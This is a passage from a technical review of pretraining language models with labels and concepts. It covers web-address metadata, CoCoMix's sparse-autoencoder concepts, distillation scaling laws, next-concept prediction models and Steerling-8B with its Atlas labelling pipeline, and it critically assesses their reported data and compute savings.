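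The two results are compatible because only Higuchi and colleagues' task requires the model to infer the source at test time. Zhu and colleagues' model always translates with the same phrasebooks, so in the formula above p(j | x) equals 1 for that single source, and the model has to learn only p(y | x, j). Higuchi and colleagues also expect labels to help with that factor, but their model has to identify which of 32 grammars each string comes from. Another difference is that their labels only name the rules, whereas the text that Zhu and colleagues put in the input states them.

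The studies agree that depending on context is risky, since the translation model failed without its phrasebooks if training had never removed any. Zhu and colleagues also found that the model memorised a rule only if the rule's absence from the context raised the training loss. By analogy, a model should learn to infer a label only if it regularly has to manage without one, which suggests withdrawing labels gradually. Neither experiment with labels tests this, because Higuchi and colleagues labelled half of the strings throughout training, and Gao and colleagues removed all labels at once in a cooldown near the end.

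### How far the result applies to web text

The web results point in the same direction. In Fan and colleagues' May study, the addresses helped more with five solved examples in the prompt than with none, which they took as confirmation of the grammar result. However, a short prompt in the grammar experiments may carry much less information than a short prompt in the web experiments. A loss of about 0.9 per character is equivalent to choosing among roughly 2.5 equally likely options for each character, while a perplexity of 13 is equivalent to choosing among 13 for each web token. By this crude measure, five grammar characters carry about as much information as two tokens of web text, and ten carry about as much as three or four. Even a benchmark question without solved examples is much longer than that. But the web has far more than 32 kinds of source, so a model may need more text to identify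 one.

The experiments also differed in their share of unlabelled text, which was half in the grammar experiment but only a tenth in the web experiments. The web models therefore had proportionally less practice at inferring the source. If this had been as damaging as in the grammar experiment, their scores on questions without solved examples should have fallen sharply, but they did not. One likely reason is that web addresses are less informative than the grammar's labels. Five labels specify the grammar's rules completely, whereas a web address leaves most of the page's content open, so a model still has to learn from the words even when it has the address.

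Higuchi and colleagues advise developers not to give a model more label information than its users' prompts are likely to reveal, but the evidence from web text does not support this as a general rule. In the grammar experiment, one label was harmless and five did the most damage. In Fan and colleagues' November study, however, only the more detailed labels helped when placed before the document. Models trained with labels did better on that study's probes, but the probes used up to 100 tokens of each document, and the gap in the grammar experiment had largely closed by that length. The probes therefore don't show whether labels weaken a web model's inference from the first few words of a text.

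Results on news text are another reason for caution about the comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on news from a single continent, with and without labels, and tested each model both ways. Perplexity was lowest for models trained and tested with labels, and highest for those trained and tested without them. Models trained with labels but tested without them fell in between, so the labels seem to have helped slightly even when absent from the test. In the grammar experiment, they made no difference to the loss.

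## Concepts extracted from a smaller language model

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called CoCoMix, short for "continuous concept mixing". It gives each token its own labels, whereas a web address is the same for every word on a page. The labels come from the activations of a small, already trained language model, so nobody had to choose the concepts, name them or annotate any text.

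The small model is the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Tack and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used it to label the text on which they trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters. Two of these three models were larger than the GPT-2 model.

### How one token gets its labels

At each token, the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers produces a vector h of 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites this vector as a few active features out of many. The one used here computes a strength for each of 32,768 features, keeps the 32 largest, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the vector from what is left:

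c_pre = E(h),  c = TopK(c_pre),  ĥ = D(c)

Training adjusts the encoder E and the decoder D to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². Because so few features can be active at once, many end up responding to a recognisable theme, and Tack and colleagues treat each feature as a concept. The features have numbers but no names. Feature 23843, for example, turned out to respond to web addresses.

Suppose the training text reads "The best platform for buying tickets is the website", and GPT-2 has just read the second "the". A feature for ticket sales is probably very active, but it says little about which word comes next. CoCoMix therefore ranks features by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one contributed to GPT-2's probability p for the word that actually follows:

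a_i = c_pre,i · ∂ log p(x_t+1) / ∂c_i

(The paper prints the formula with −log p, which would give higher scores to features that make the right word less likely. This is probably a mistake.) With invented numbers, the ticket feature might have a strength of 5.0 and raise log p("website") by 0.02 per extra unit, for a score of 0.10. The web-address feature might have a strength of only 2.0 but raise log p("website") by 0.30 per extra unit, for a score of 0.60. The four features with the highest scores become the token's labels.

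The new model then reads the same text. From its own vector at the second "the", taken at an early or middle layer, an extra output z scores all 32,768 features and converts the scores to probabilities q. The auxiliary loss is

L_concept = −(1/4) · Σ log q(i), summed over the four labels i

If the model gives the labels probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, this loss is 3.45. It can't fall below log 4, about 1.39, because the four probabilities sum to at most 1 and the loss is lowest when each is 0.25.

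GPT-2's input included the word "website" when the labels were chosen, but the new model has to predict the labels without it. The labels are therefore a coarse description of the answer, like SenseBERT's categories of meaning. They are a better fit than a topic label for Wu's rule of thumb about predicting parts of the desired target.

In the last step, the model keeps its highest-scoring features and compresses them into one vector of the same width as its own representations:

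ĉ_t = W · TopK(z_t) + b

The new model inserts this vector into the sequence, so the remaining layers process h_1, ĉ_1, h_2, ĉ_2 and so on, where h now stands for the new model's own vectors. The total loss is the ordinary loss, computed with the inserted vectors present, plus 0.1 times L_concept. In the example, the labels add 0.345 to the total loss. After training, the model no longer needs GPT-2 because it makes its own concept predictions.

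The ordinary vectors continue through the network alongside the inserted ones, so this is not a bottleneck. The next-token loss also trains the scores in z, so they can carry information beyond the concepts, as the scores did in the image models with concept leakage.

### The reported saving

The main runs used 200 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection built to resemble GPT-2's training text. At 1.38 billion parameters, CoCoMix matched the final validation perplexity of ordinary training with about 43 billion fewer tokens, or 21.5 per cent less data. Unlike the saving from web addresses, this one shows up in perplexity, and it doesn't require a label at test time.

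The saving is in tokens processed, not distinct text. OpenWebText holds fewer than 10 billion tokens, so each model was trained on more than 20 passes over it. As with the image models, extra targets may help more with that much repetition than in ordinary language pretraining.

A second set of runs, each on 20 billion tokens, included distillation, so the student learned both to predict the next token and to match GPT-2's probabilities for it. Perplexity is averaged over three collections of text, and accuracy over five benchmarks.

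| Model size and measure | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million, perplexity | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| 69 million, accuracy | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| 386 million, perplexity | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| 386 million, accuracy | 46.8 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| 1.38 billion, perplexity | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| 1.38 billion, accuracy | 48.7 | 49.1 | 49.7 |

CoCoMix beats the ordinary model in every row, but single tests account for most of the average gains. At 386 million parameters, about 85 per cent of the perplexity gain comes from LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. CoCoMix lowered perplexity there from 26.3 to 19.3, but only from 16.3 to 15.9 on OpenWebText itself. At 1.38 billion parameters, three fifths of the accuracy gain comes from WinoGrande, where the ordinary model scored 50.0 per cent, which is chance level for questions with two possible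 answers. The figures have no error bars.

### Predicting concepts and inserting them

Tack and colleagues tested the method's components separately, using the 69-million-parameter model and 20 billion tokens. Training the model to predict the concepts, without inserting anything, lowered perplexity modestly. Inserting a vector without training it to represent concepts had little effect, although it added parameters. Predicting concepts and inserting the resulting vector together worked best. Adding the concept vector to the existing representation, instead of inserting it as a separate item, also beat ordinary training, but by a smaller margin than insertion did.

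Using the most active features as labels, instead of those with the highest attribution scores, made training 17.5 per cent less efficient. Training the model to reproduce GPT-2's whole vector, with no autoencoder, made perplexity worse. By contrast, image generators learned faster when they matched all of DINOv2's features. Tack and colleagues suspect that the full vector contains noise that the autoencoder filters out. A larger student may also need to discard some of what a small teacher represents, and in the 386-million-parameter model about 6 per cent of the features had weights close to zero in W.

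Any inserted vector gives the network more computation per token. To control for this, Tack and colleagues inserted, at the same layer, a learned "pause" vector with no concept attached, and found that CoCoMix did better. Papernotes' *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, an automated summary of Tack and colleagues' (2026) conference version, gives perplexities of 25.3 for ordinary training, 25.1 with pauses and 24.7 with concepts. By these figures, roughly two thirds of the gain would come from the concepts and one third from the extra computation. The differences are small, so this split is only a rough guide.

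The labels also helped on text unlike GPT-2's training data. When Tack and colleagues pretrained on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, CoCoMix stayed ahead of ordinary training, while distillation fell behind it partway through. Concepts learned from general web text were apparently still useful for mathematics, but GPT-2's next-token predictions were not.

### Steering with a borrowed feature

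The extra output scores the autoencoder's features, so a user can multiply one score and see what the model writes. Tack and colleagues did this with the 386-million-parameter model and the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the". Strengthening feature 23843 made the model write "Ticketmaster.com". Strengthening the same feature inside GPT-2 also produced a web address, so the new model had learned to use the feature much as GPT-2 does.

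The steering examples are few and selected, no success rate is reported, and some of the results are poor. Strengthening a feature that represents months and years produced nearly unreadable text. With a different prompt, strengthening a phone feature led GPT-2 to write about Android devices but led the CoCoMix model to write about a relational database. Users also have to work out what each feature responds to before steering with it, which is unnecessary for Steerling-8B's human-named concepts.

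Tack and colleagues suggest that developers might make models safer by leaving unsafe concepts out of the labels. They did not test this, and it seems unlikely to be enough, since the training text would still contain those concepts and the model would learn them from the ordinary loss.

### How much of the saving survives

The comparison with ordinary training matches the number of active parameters but not the amount of computation. In the 1.38-billion-parameter model, concepts enter after the sixth of 24 layers, so the other 18 layers process two vectors for every token, which is equivalent to 6 + 2 × 18 = 42 layers processing one. Training with concepts takes about 1.67 times as much computation per token as ordinary training, counting multiplications by weights and including the output layers, the concept predictor and the ordinary model's slightly wider layers.

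Labelling also takes compute. Each token requires a forward pass through GPT-2 and the encoder, and the attribution score requires a backward pass through GPT-2's upper half and the decoder. Together, these take about half a billion operations per token. Training a billion-parameter student takes far more compute per token than this, but training the smallest student takes less.

In the table, 1 is the computation that ordinary training uses on one token for a model of the same size. All the figures are estimates from the published layer sizes.

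| | 69 million | 386 million | 1.38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training CoCoMix on one token | 1.17 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| Labelling one token | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Token saving needed to break even, if labels are free | 15% | 37% | 40% |
| Token saving needed to break even, if every token is labelled afresh | 58% | 45% | 42% |

At 1.38 billion parameters, CoCoMix reached the same perplexity as ordinary training with 21.5 per cent fewer tokens. It still needed about 0.785 × 1.67 = 1.31 times as much computation, not counting the computation needed to produce the labels.

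The smallest model does better because it has fewer layers after the insertion and uses a larger share of its computation for the output layer. Papernotes reports 3.37 × 10¹⁸ operations for CoCoMix and 2.88 × 10¹⁸ for ordinary training over 20 billion tokens, the same ratio of 1.17. It also reports that CoCoMix needed 141 billion tokens to match 200 billion, apparently at this size. That would cut computation by about 17 per cent if labelling took no computation. If developers labelled OpenWebText once and stored the results for later passes, the saving would be a little over 10 per cent.

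A CoCoMix model inserts a vector after every token that it reads or writes, so the largest one also takes about two thirds more computation to run after training. CoCoMix could still suit a developer with plenty of processors and little text, but such a developer could instead, for example, use a larger model or average several models, an approach that Kim and colleagues studied.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

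Ordinary distillation is the obvious alternative, since it also takes targets from a finished model but leaves the student's design unchanged. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied when distillation is worth using. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1 per cent.

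By the usual rule of thumb, the computation for a student with N_S parameters and D_S tokens, and a teacher with N_T parameters and D_T tokens, is

6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T

The first term covers the student's training, the second covers running the teacher on the student's text, and the third covers the teacher's training. A developer who already has a teacher can drop the third term, and one who stores the teacher's outputs and reuses them for many students can nearly drop the second.

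Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of data or computation that grows with the student's size. If a developer trains a teacher for only one student, the student always ends up worse than if all the computation had gone into training it directly.

They also found that the teacher's size and amount of training data matter only through their effect on its loss. Lowering that loss helps only up to a point, because the student can't imitate a teacher that is too far ahead and can end up worse. Similarly, the encoder that was best at recognising objects was a poor teacher for image generators.

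These results make CoCoMix's lead over distillation less impressive. GPT-2 is a weak teacher for a model with 386 million or 1.38 billion parameters. A very capable student that only imitates its teacher ends up near the teacher's loss, so there was little reason to expect distillation to do well. At 69 million parameters, where the teacher was larger than the student, the two methods nearly tied on average perplexity (58.5 and 58.2). CoCoMix's main achievement is extracting something useful from a teacher that was too weak to help much through distillation.

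But a developer could use a stronger teacher than GPT-2. When the model being trained has 1.38 billion parameters, running GPT-2 for distillation adds only 3 per cent to the computation of ordinary training, whereas CoCoMix's inserted vectors add 67 per cent. With that much extra computation, a developer could run an existing teacher of about 2.8 billion parameters on every token, and the resulting student would need no extra computation when used. Tack and colleagues did not compare CoCoMix with distillation from a teacher of that size.

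### Concepts that the model learns for itself

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) removed the teacher in the most direct successor, *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. They trained models called ConceptLM to predict a summary of the next four tokens, computed from the models' own representations.

The model averages its vectors over each group of four tokens to get a concept c_m. A few extra layers read the earlier concepts and predict the next one. To keep the predictions within bounds, these layers must build them from learned codebooks. Liu and colleagues split the concept vector into segments and gave each segment its own codebook of 64 vectors e_1 … e_64. The layers output a weight w_n for each vector, and the predicted segment is Σ w_n · e_n. Joining the segments gives the prediction ĉ_m, and the auxiliary loss is

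L_NCP = average of ‖ĉ_m − c_m‖²

A further loss moves the codebook vectors towards the concepts that occur. The model then adds ĉ_m to its representations of individual tokens, with a delay so that the answer doesn't leak into the prediction. "Concept" means much less here than in CoCoMix, because the codes have no names and the target is the averaged vector itself. The codes restrict what the model can predict but are not labels.

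The extra layers add little computation because they process only one vector for every four tokens. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 8 billion tokens, and smaller ones on 300 billion. They report matching their largest ordinary models with 76 per cent of the tokens and 81 per cent of the computation, so most of the saving in tokens is also a saving in computation.

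It is less clear that predicting concepts is the cause. In a 160-million-parameter model that already had the extra layers, adding the two concept losses raised average accuracy from 39.6 to 40.3 but left perplexity on the training distribution unchanged at 12.64. At 1.5 billion parameters, an earlier design with similar layers but no explicit concept target scored 45.0, compared with 45.1 for ConceptLM, and its average perplexity was slightly better. When Liu and colleagues added concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 9.6 billion more tokens, the model averaged 47.6, compared with 47.5 after the same training without the layers.

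*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026), from an overlapping group in Shanghai, describes the largest test so far. The team built an 8.9-billion-parameter model based on the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and trained it on the same 5.73 trillion tokens. It reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3 per cent of the tokens. It averaged 49.0 on the benchmarks, against 46.6 for OLMo, and scored 45.3 against 39.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After a second stage of pretraining on more selective data, its overall lead shrank to 0.6 points and it was slightly worse than OLMo at programming.

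A data saving of nearly half would be far more than any other method in this area has achieved, but the two models differ in more than concept prediction. The new one has about a quarter more parameters and a different optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. The Intern-NCP Team therefore ran a fairer comparison, training every model with the same recipe on the first 200 billion tokens, about 3.5 per cent of the full run. The concept model clearly beat an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. It almost matched an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, which used 18 per cent more computation, so at equal size the concept model saved computation but not data.

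The Intern-NCP Team also added the components one at a time. The concept layers lowered the training loss, extra connections between layers lowered it further, and the concept loss brought another improvement. The connections are a separate change from the concept loss, although some of them run to and from the concept layers. In a 1-billion-parameter version, adding all the connections lowered the training loss by 0.032, and adding only those within each part of the network lowered it by 0.027. The whole gap between the large model and OLMo was 0.091.

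*Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) uses predictions of internal representations only as a training signal, which avoids CoCoMix's extra computation at inference. *ConceptMoE* merges similar tokens into single units and reports a gain of 0.9 points on language tasks with parameters and computation held equal.

Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* uses unordered groups of neighbouring tokens instead of concepts. The model reads and predicts these groups for the first 20 to 40 per cent of training, then trains in the ordinary way. Nous Research reports that this makes pretraining two to three times faster for the same computation, in models with up to 10 billion parameters, and the finished model has the same design as an ordinary one. Coarse targets early in training can evidently be useful even when they are only the next few tokens in any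 order.

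## Steerling-8B, a language model trained on 33,000 labelled concepts

CoCoMix's concepts have no names, but the company Guide Labs began with a list of 33,732 named concepts. It labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them and trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to express its predictions in terms of these concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

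Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then trained it on 150 billion more with a larger share of mathematics and code, a stage they call mid-training. They wanted a model whose outputs people can trace and control. Their experiments mostly leave open whether the labels also reduced the amount of data needed.

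### How Atlas labelled the corpus

Guide Labs' labelling system, Atlas, first cut a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of consecutive whole sentences. Each chunk was about 150 tokens long, or 256 in mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, describing features such as its topic, purpose and tone. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) gives the example of a passage about two gods competing to marry the goddess Inanna, which received tags such as "mesopotamian-mythology", "goddess-suitors" and "character-conflicts".

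This produced about 500 million tags. Of these, 14 million were distinct, and many were near-synonyms. Atlas grouped them by meaning into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and Atlas discarded the 17,443 clusters that scored too low. Mistral then named the rest, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. For example, the tag "goddess-suitors" ended up under "Divine Feminine Figures", and "character-conflicts" under "Interpersonal disputes". The team added about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

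To label the full corpus, the team trained a much smaller annotator, based on an open text encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. It labelled about 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the labelling took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 2 per cent of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B.

### How good the labels are

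Mistral also scored the labels from 1 to 5 for how strongly each concept was present in its chunk. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts that replaced them 3.50, and the annotator's labels on new chunks 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a score of 2 as a success, although the scoring instructions describe it as "weakly present/tangentially related". Mistral had written the tags, so it was partly scoring its own output. Human raters scored small samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher, but they did not rate the annotator's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from.

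A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so the team also had people check the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, the team listed the words that occur unusually often in its chunks. Nine annotators saw only these words and tried to name what they had in common. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, and that the words were incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent.

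Eight people then rated several possible names for the same word lists without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team picked those concepts. Mistral had an advantage over the human writers because it was given 50 to 100 tags from each cluster, while they were given only the word list. The ratings, which covered 34 concepts, are good evidence that the names make sense, but they did not test whether the annotator attaches the names to the right passages.

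### Known concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model fills it in over many steps. During training, a random share of the tokens is masked, and the model predicts them from the rest of the block and the text before it.

At each position the network computes a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would convert h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B's concept module first splits it into three parts:

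h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ k_i · K_i,  û = Σ u_j · U_j

Here k_i is the activation of known concept i, a number between 0 and 1, and K_i is a vector the model learns for that concept. The terms u_j and U_j are the same quantities for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The remainder ε is whatever the concepts don't account for.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score splits in the same way. If the score for "enzyme" is 7, for example, 4 points might come from known concepts (including 3 from *biology*), 2 from discovered concepts and 1 from the remainder. From mid-training onwards, the module uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at a time, so the list is short enough for a person to read.

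The three parts add up to h exactly because the remainder, ε, is defined as h − k̂ − û, so they would do so even if the concepts were meaningless. The module therefore constrains the model much less than the bottlenecks for birds and X-rays, where all information had to pass through the named concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version with no remainder. When Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder from a smaller model, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. They kept the remainder but dropped it at random during training to reduce the model's reliance on it.

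Researchers interpret a discovered concept by looking at the tokens it makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists discovered concepts such as British spelling, numbers written as words, and the word for "you" in six languages. On a coherence measure computed from the model's vectors, discovered concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30 and known ones 0.35 to 0.45.

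### The four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, each with a weight of 1:

- The token loss is the ordinary loss on the masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the activations of the known concepts with Atlas's labels.
- The reconstruction loss pulls û towards h minus the vectors of the labelled concepts, so that the discovered concepts cover what the labels miss.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

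Atlas labels whole chunks, whereas the module needs an activation for every token. The concept loss connects the two by computing the probability P that the concept is present in at least one masked token. This is one minus the probability that it is absent from all of them:

P = 1 − (1 − k_1) · (1 − k_2) · … · (1 − k_T)

Here k_t is the concept's activation at masked token t. Suppose a chunk has three masked tokens, with activations for *biology* of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The probabilities of absence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product is 0.216, so P is 0.784. If the chunk has the label *biology*, the loss for this concept is −log 0.784, or 0.24. If it doesn't, the loss is −log 0.216, or 1.53.

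Each token's activation is computed from a score that can take any value. When the label is present, a gradient step raises these scores in proportion to the current activations, here by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.19 (times the step size). The token with the highest biology activation therefore gets the largest increase. Over many chunks, the activation should concentrate on tokens that distinguish biology from other subjects, even though nobody has marked those tokens.

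This doesn't guarantee that the model locates the concept precisely. In a chunk with 75 masked tokens, an activation of only 0.05 on each gives P = 1 − 0.95⁷⁵ ≈ 0.98. The loss also treats a concept as absent if Atlas didn't label it, even though Atlas may have missed it. If the annotator tends to overlook a concept, the model learns to overlook it too.

The reconstruction and independence losses update only the part of the module that handles discovered concepts, so the concept loss is the only one of the three extra losses that can change the rest of the network. Its influence there was probably weak, because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts and was 0.002 at the end of training, when the token loss was about 2.7. A loss's size is only a rough guide to the size of its gradient, but a thousandfold difference makes a large gain in data efficiency less likely.

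### From true labels to the model's own predictions

Early in training, the known activations are little better than guesses, and relying on them would risk concept leakage. With probability α, the training software therefore replaces k̂ with the sum of the vectors for the concepts that Atlas assigned to the chunk. It lowers α from 1 to 0.5 by the midpoint of pretraining, then to 0 during mid-training, because users' prompts have no labels.

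This resembles the independent training of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models at α = 1 and their joint training at α = 0. For much of pretraining, Steerling-8B both predicts the labels and receives them, as SenseBERT does.

Feeding in true labels also gives the concept vectors their meaning. Whenever a chunk has the label *biology*, the vector for *biology* contributes to the predictions, so the token loss moves that vector towards words common in biology. Madsen and colleagues lowered α to 0 during pretraining in an experiment with smaller models. Benchmark scores did not change, but a rating of how well the vectors matched their concepts' names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

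### The scaling experiment

To find out what the concept module costs, the team compared four families of models: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models, and versions of both with the module. They gave each family four computation budgets. The budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the module and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ with it. For each budget they trained four to six sizes of model, giving smaller models more tokens so that the total computation stayed about the same, and then estimated the best size and the lowest loss. Across budgets, they fitted

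best size ∝ C^(α_P),  lowest loss ∝ C^(α_L)

where C is the computation. They also fitted a formula in which the loss levels off at a floor, L∞, however large the model and its data become:

L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The table gives 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Family | Size exponent α_P | Loss exponent α_L | Loss floor L∞ |
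|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 (no interval given) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

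According to the loss exponents, doubling the computation lowers the loss by 4.9 per cent in diffusion models with concepts and by 3.6 per cent in those without. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to a handicap that shrinks with size. Every concept model has the same list of concepts, so the concept module makes up 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The small concept models do unusually badly for their computation, which makes the later improvement look fast.

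The full-size model's loss supports this explanation. If the steep line had continued, Steerling-8B's loss would have been about 2.25. The formula with a floor predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

That prediction extends the fit to about 250 times the largest budget in the experiment, and an error of 4 per cent is small for such a long extrapolation. But even at the steepest fitted rate, lowering the loss from 2.72 to 2.61 would take about 1.8 times as much computation. The estimated floor is also very uncertain. Because there is no 8-billion-parameter version without concepts, the result shows only that the loss of concept models is fairly predictable, not whether the concepts raise or lower it.

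### A small cost, but no demonstrated data saving

Ismail and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on data efficiency. They trained next-token and diffusion models at three sizes each, with and without the concept module, on the same data, and tracked average accuracy on five benchmarks. The learning curves with and without the module almost overlapped. When they plotted loss and error against computation, the module added "a modest constant penalty".

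If the curves overlap, both kinds of model need about the same number of tokens to reach a given score, so the data saving is close to zero. But the models with the module were both trained with labels and constrained to predict through concepts. The curves could therefore overlap because the labels helped and the module did harm by about the same amount.

The labels would offset the computation they add if they saved 6 or 7 per cent of the training tokens. The module adds about 3 per cent to the computation for each token, by a rough estimate from the published layer sizes. The annotator adds another 2 per cent, and Mistral's tags perhaps 1 or 2. The largest CoCoMix model saved 21.5 per cent of its tokens, but needed to save about 42 per cent to offset its own added computation.

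Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with six other open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After mid-training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 over seven benchmarks. Llama 2 and DeepSeek, both with 7 billion parameters, averaged 48.2 and 49.3, and the other four averaged between 60.0 and 67.3.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the models also differ in their data, design and training schedule. Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from the mathematics problems of GSM8K, on which it scored 44.4 against 13.1 and 17.4. On the other six benchmarks it averaged 52.9, behind Llama 2 at 54.0 and DeepSeek at 54.6. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 before mid-training, which added mathematical text. Much of its pretraining text also came from Nemotron-CC-HQ, a more recent collection that includes questions and answers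 written by language models. Better data could explain its results even if training on concepts had no benefit.

Researchers could settle the question by training three models on the same text: a plain diffusion model, one with the concept module but no labels, so that every concept is discovered, and one with the module and Atlas's labels. The difference between the first two would show how much the module hurts performance, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of the labels. Shuffling the labels, as Caruana did, would hurt the control model more than removing them, because training feeds the labels into the predictions and wrong labels would make those predictions worse.

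The team tested seven design choices on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, but trained every model with labels. A control run of that size without labels would take about half a per cent of the computation used for Steerling-8B.

### Four measures of interpretability

The team also asked whether interpretability improves with scale, and used four measures:

- Concept loss is the training loss of the same name, computed on new text.
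- Independence loss is also the training loss, and is lower when known and discovered concepts overlap less.
- Concept contribution is the share of each token's score that comes from concepts and not from the remainder. It would be 6/7, or 86 per cent, in the "enzyme" example.
- Concept alignment is Mistral's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. For *academic publishers*, tokens such as "Wiley" and "ISBN" would count as matches.

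In both families of concept models, all four improved as computation increased. The table compares predictions from the small diffusion models with Steerling-8B's actual results. One prediction uses only total computation, and the other uses model size and number of tokens separately. Both are for the mid-trained model.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and tokens | After pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
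|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that independence was better than predicted, at 1.55 against 2.16. But it was much worse than the 0.62 predicted from size and tokens, and that prediction method had fitted the small models more closely.

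Three of the measures are tied to training objectives, so it is unsurprising that larger models do better on them. Concept loss and independence loss are objectives, and the reconstruction loss trains the model to shrink the remainder, which raises concept contribution. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the related concern that training on a model's internals could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions.

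The absolute values are also hard to interpret. The annotator assigns about eight concepts to a chunk, so a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a concept loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts, which means that the model scores a positive case above a negative one about 96 times in 100. Concept contribution counts discovered concepts as well as known ones, so a value of 0.876 doesn't show how much the labelled concepts contribute. Guide Labs also reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that known and discovered concepts together carry most of the information needed.

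Concept alignment is the best evidence of the four. No loss directly linked a concept's vector to particular words during pretraining, yet Mistral's average rating was 3.73 by the end. Mid-training added such a loss, but the rating rose only to 3.77.

These measures require concept vectors, which an ordinary model lacks, so they can't show whether the labels changed the network's own representations. Ismail and colleagues also trained probes and found concepts easier to detect in the concept module's output than in the remainder, as one would expect from the training objectives. A better test would be to probe h itself for properties that Atlas never labelled, in models trained with and without labels.

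### Problems that appeared only at full scale

Madsen and colleagues report four problems during pretraining. One was the masking schedule, which gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20 to 80 per cent. In a small experiment, this schedule had done slightly better than masking at a uniformly random rate. In the full run, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall when the share reached about half, and eventually dropped roughly a quarter below their peak. Switching to a uniformly random rate for 10 billion tokens of mid-training raised the MMLU score from 29.8 to 41.6 per cent, while a version that kept the heavy masking fell to 28.0.

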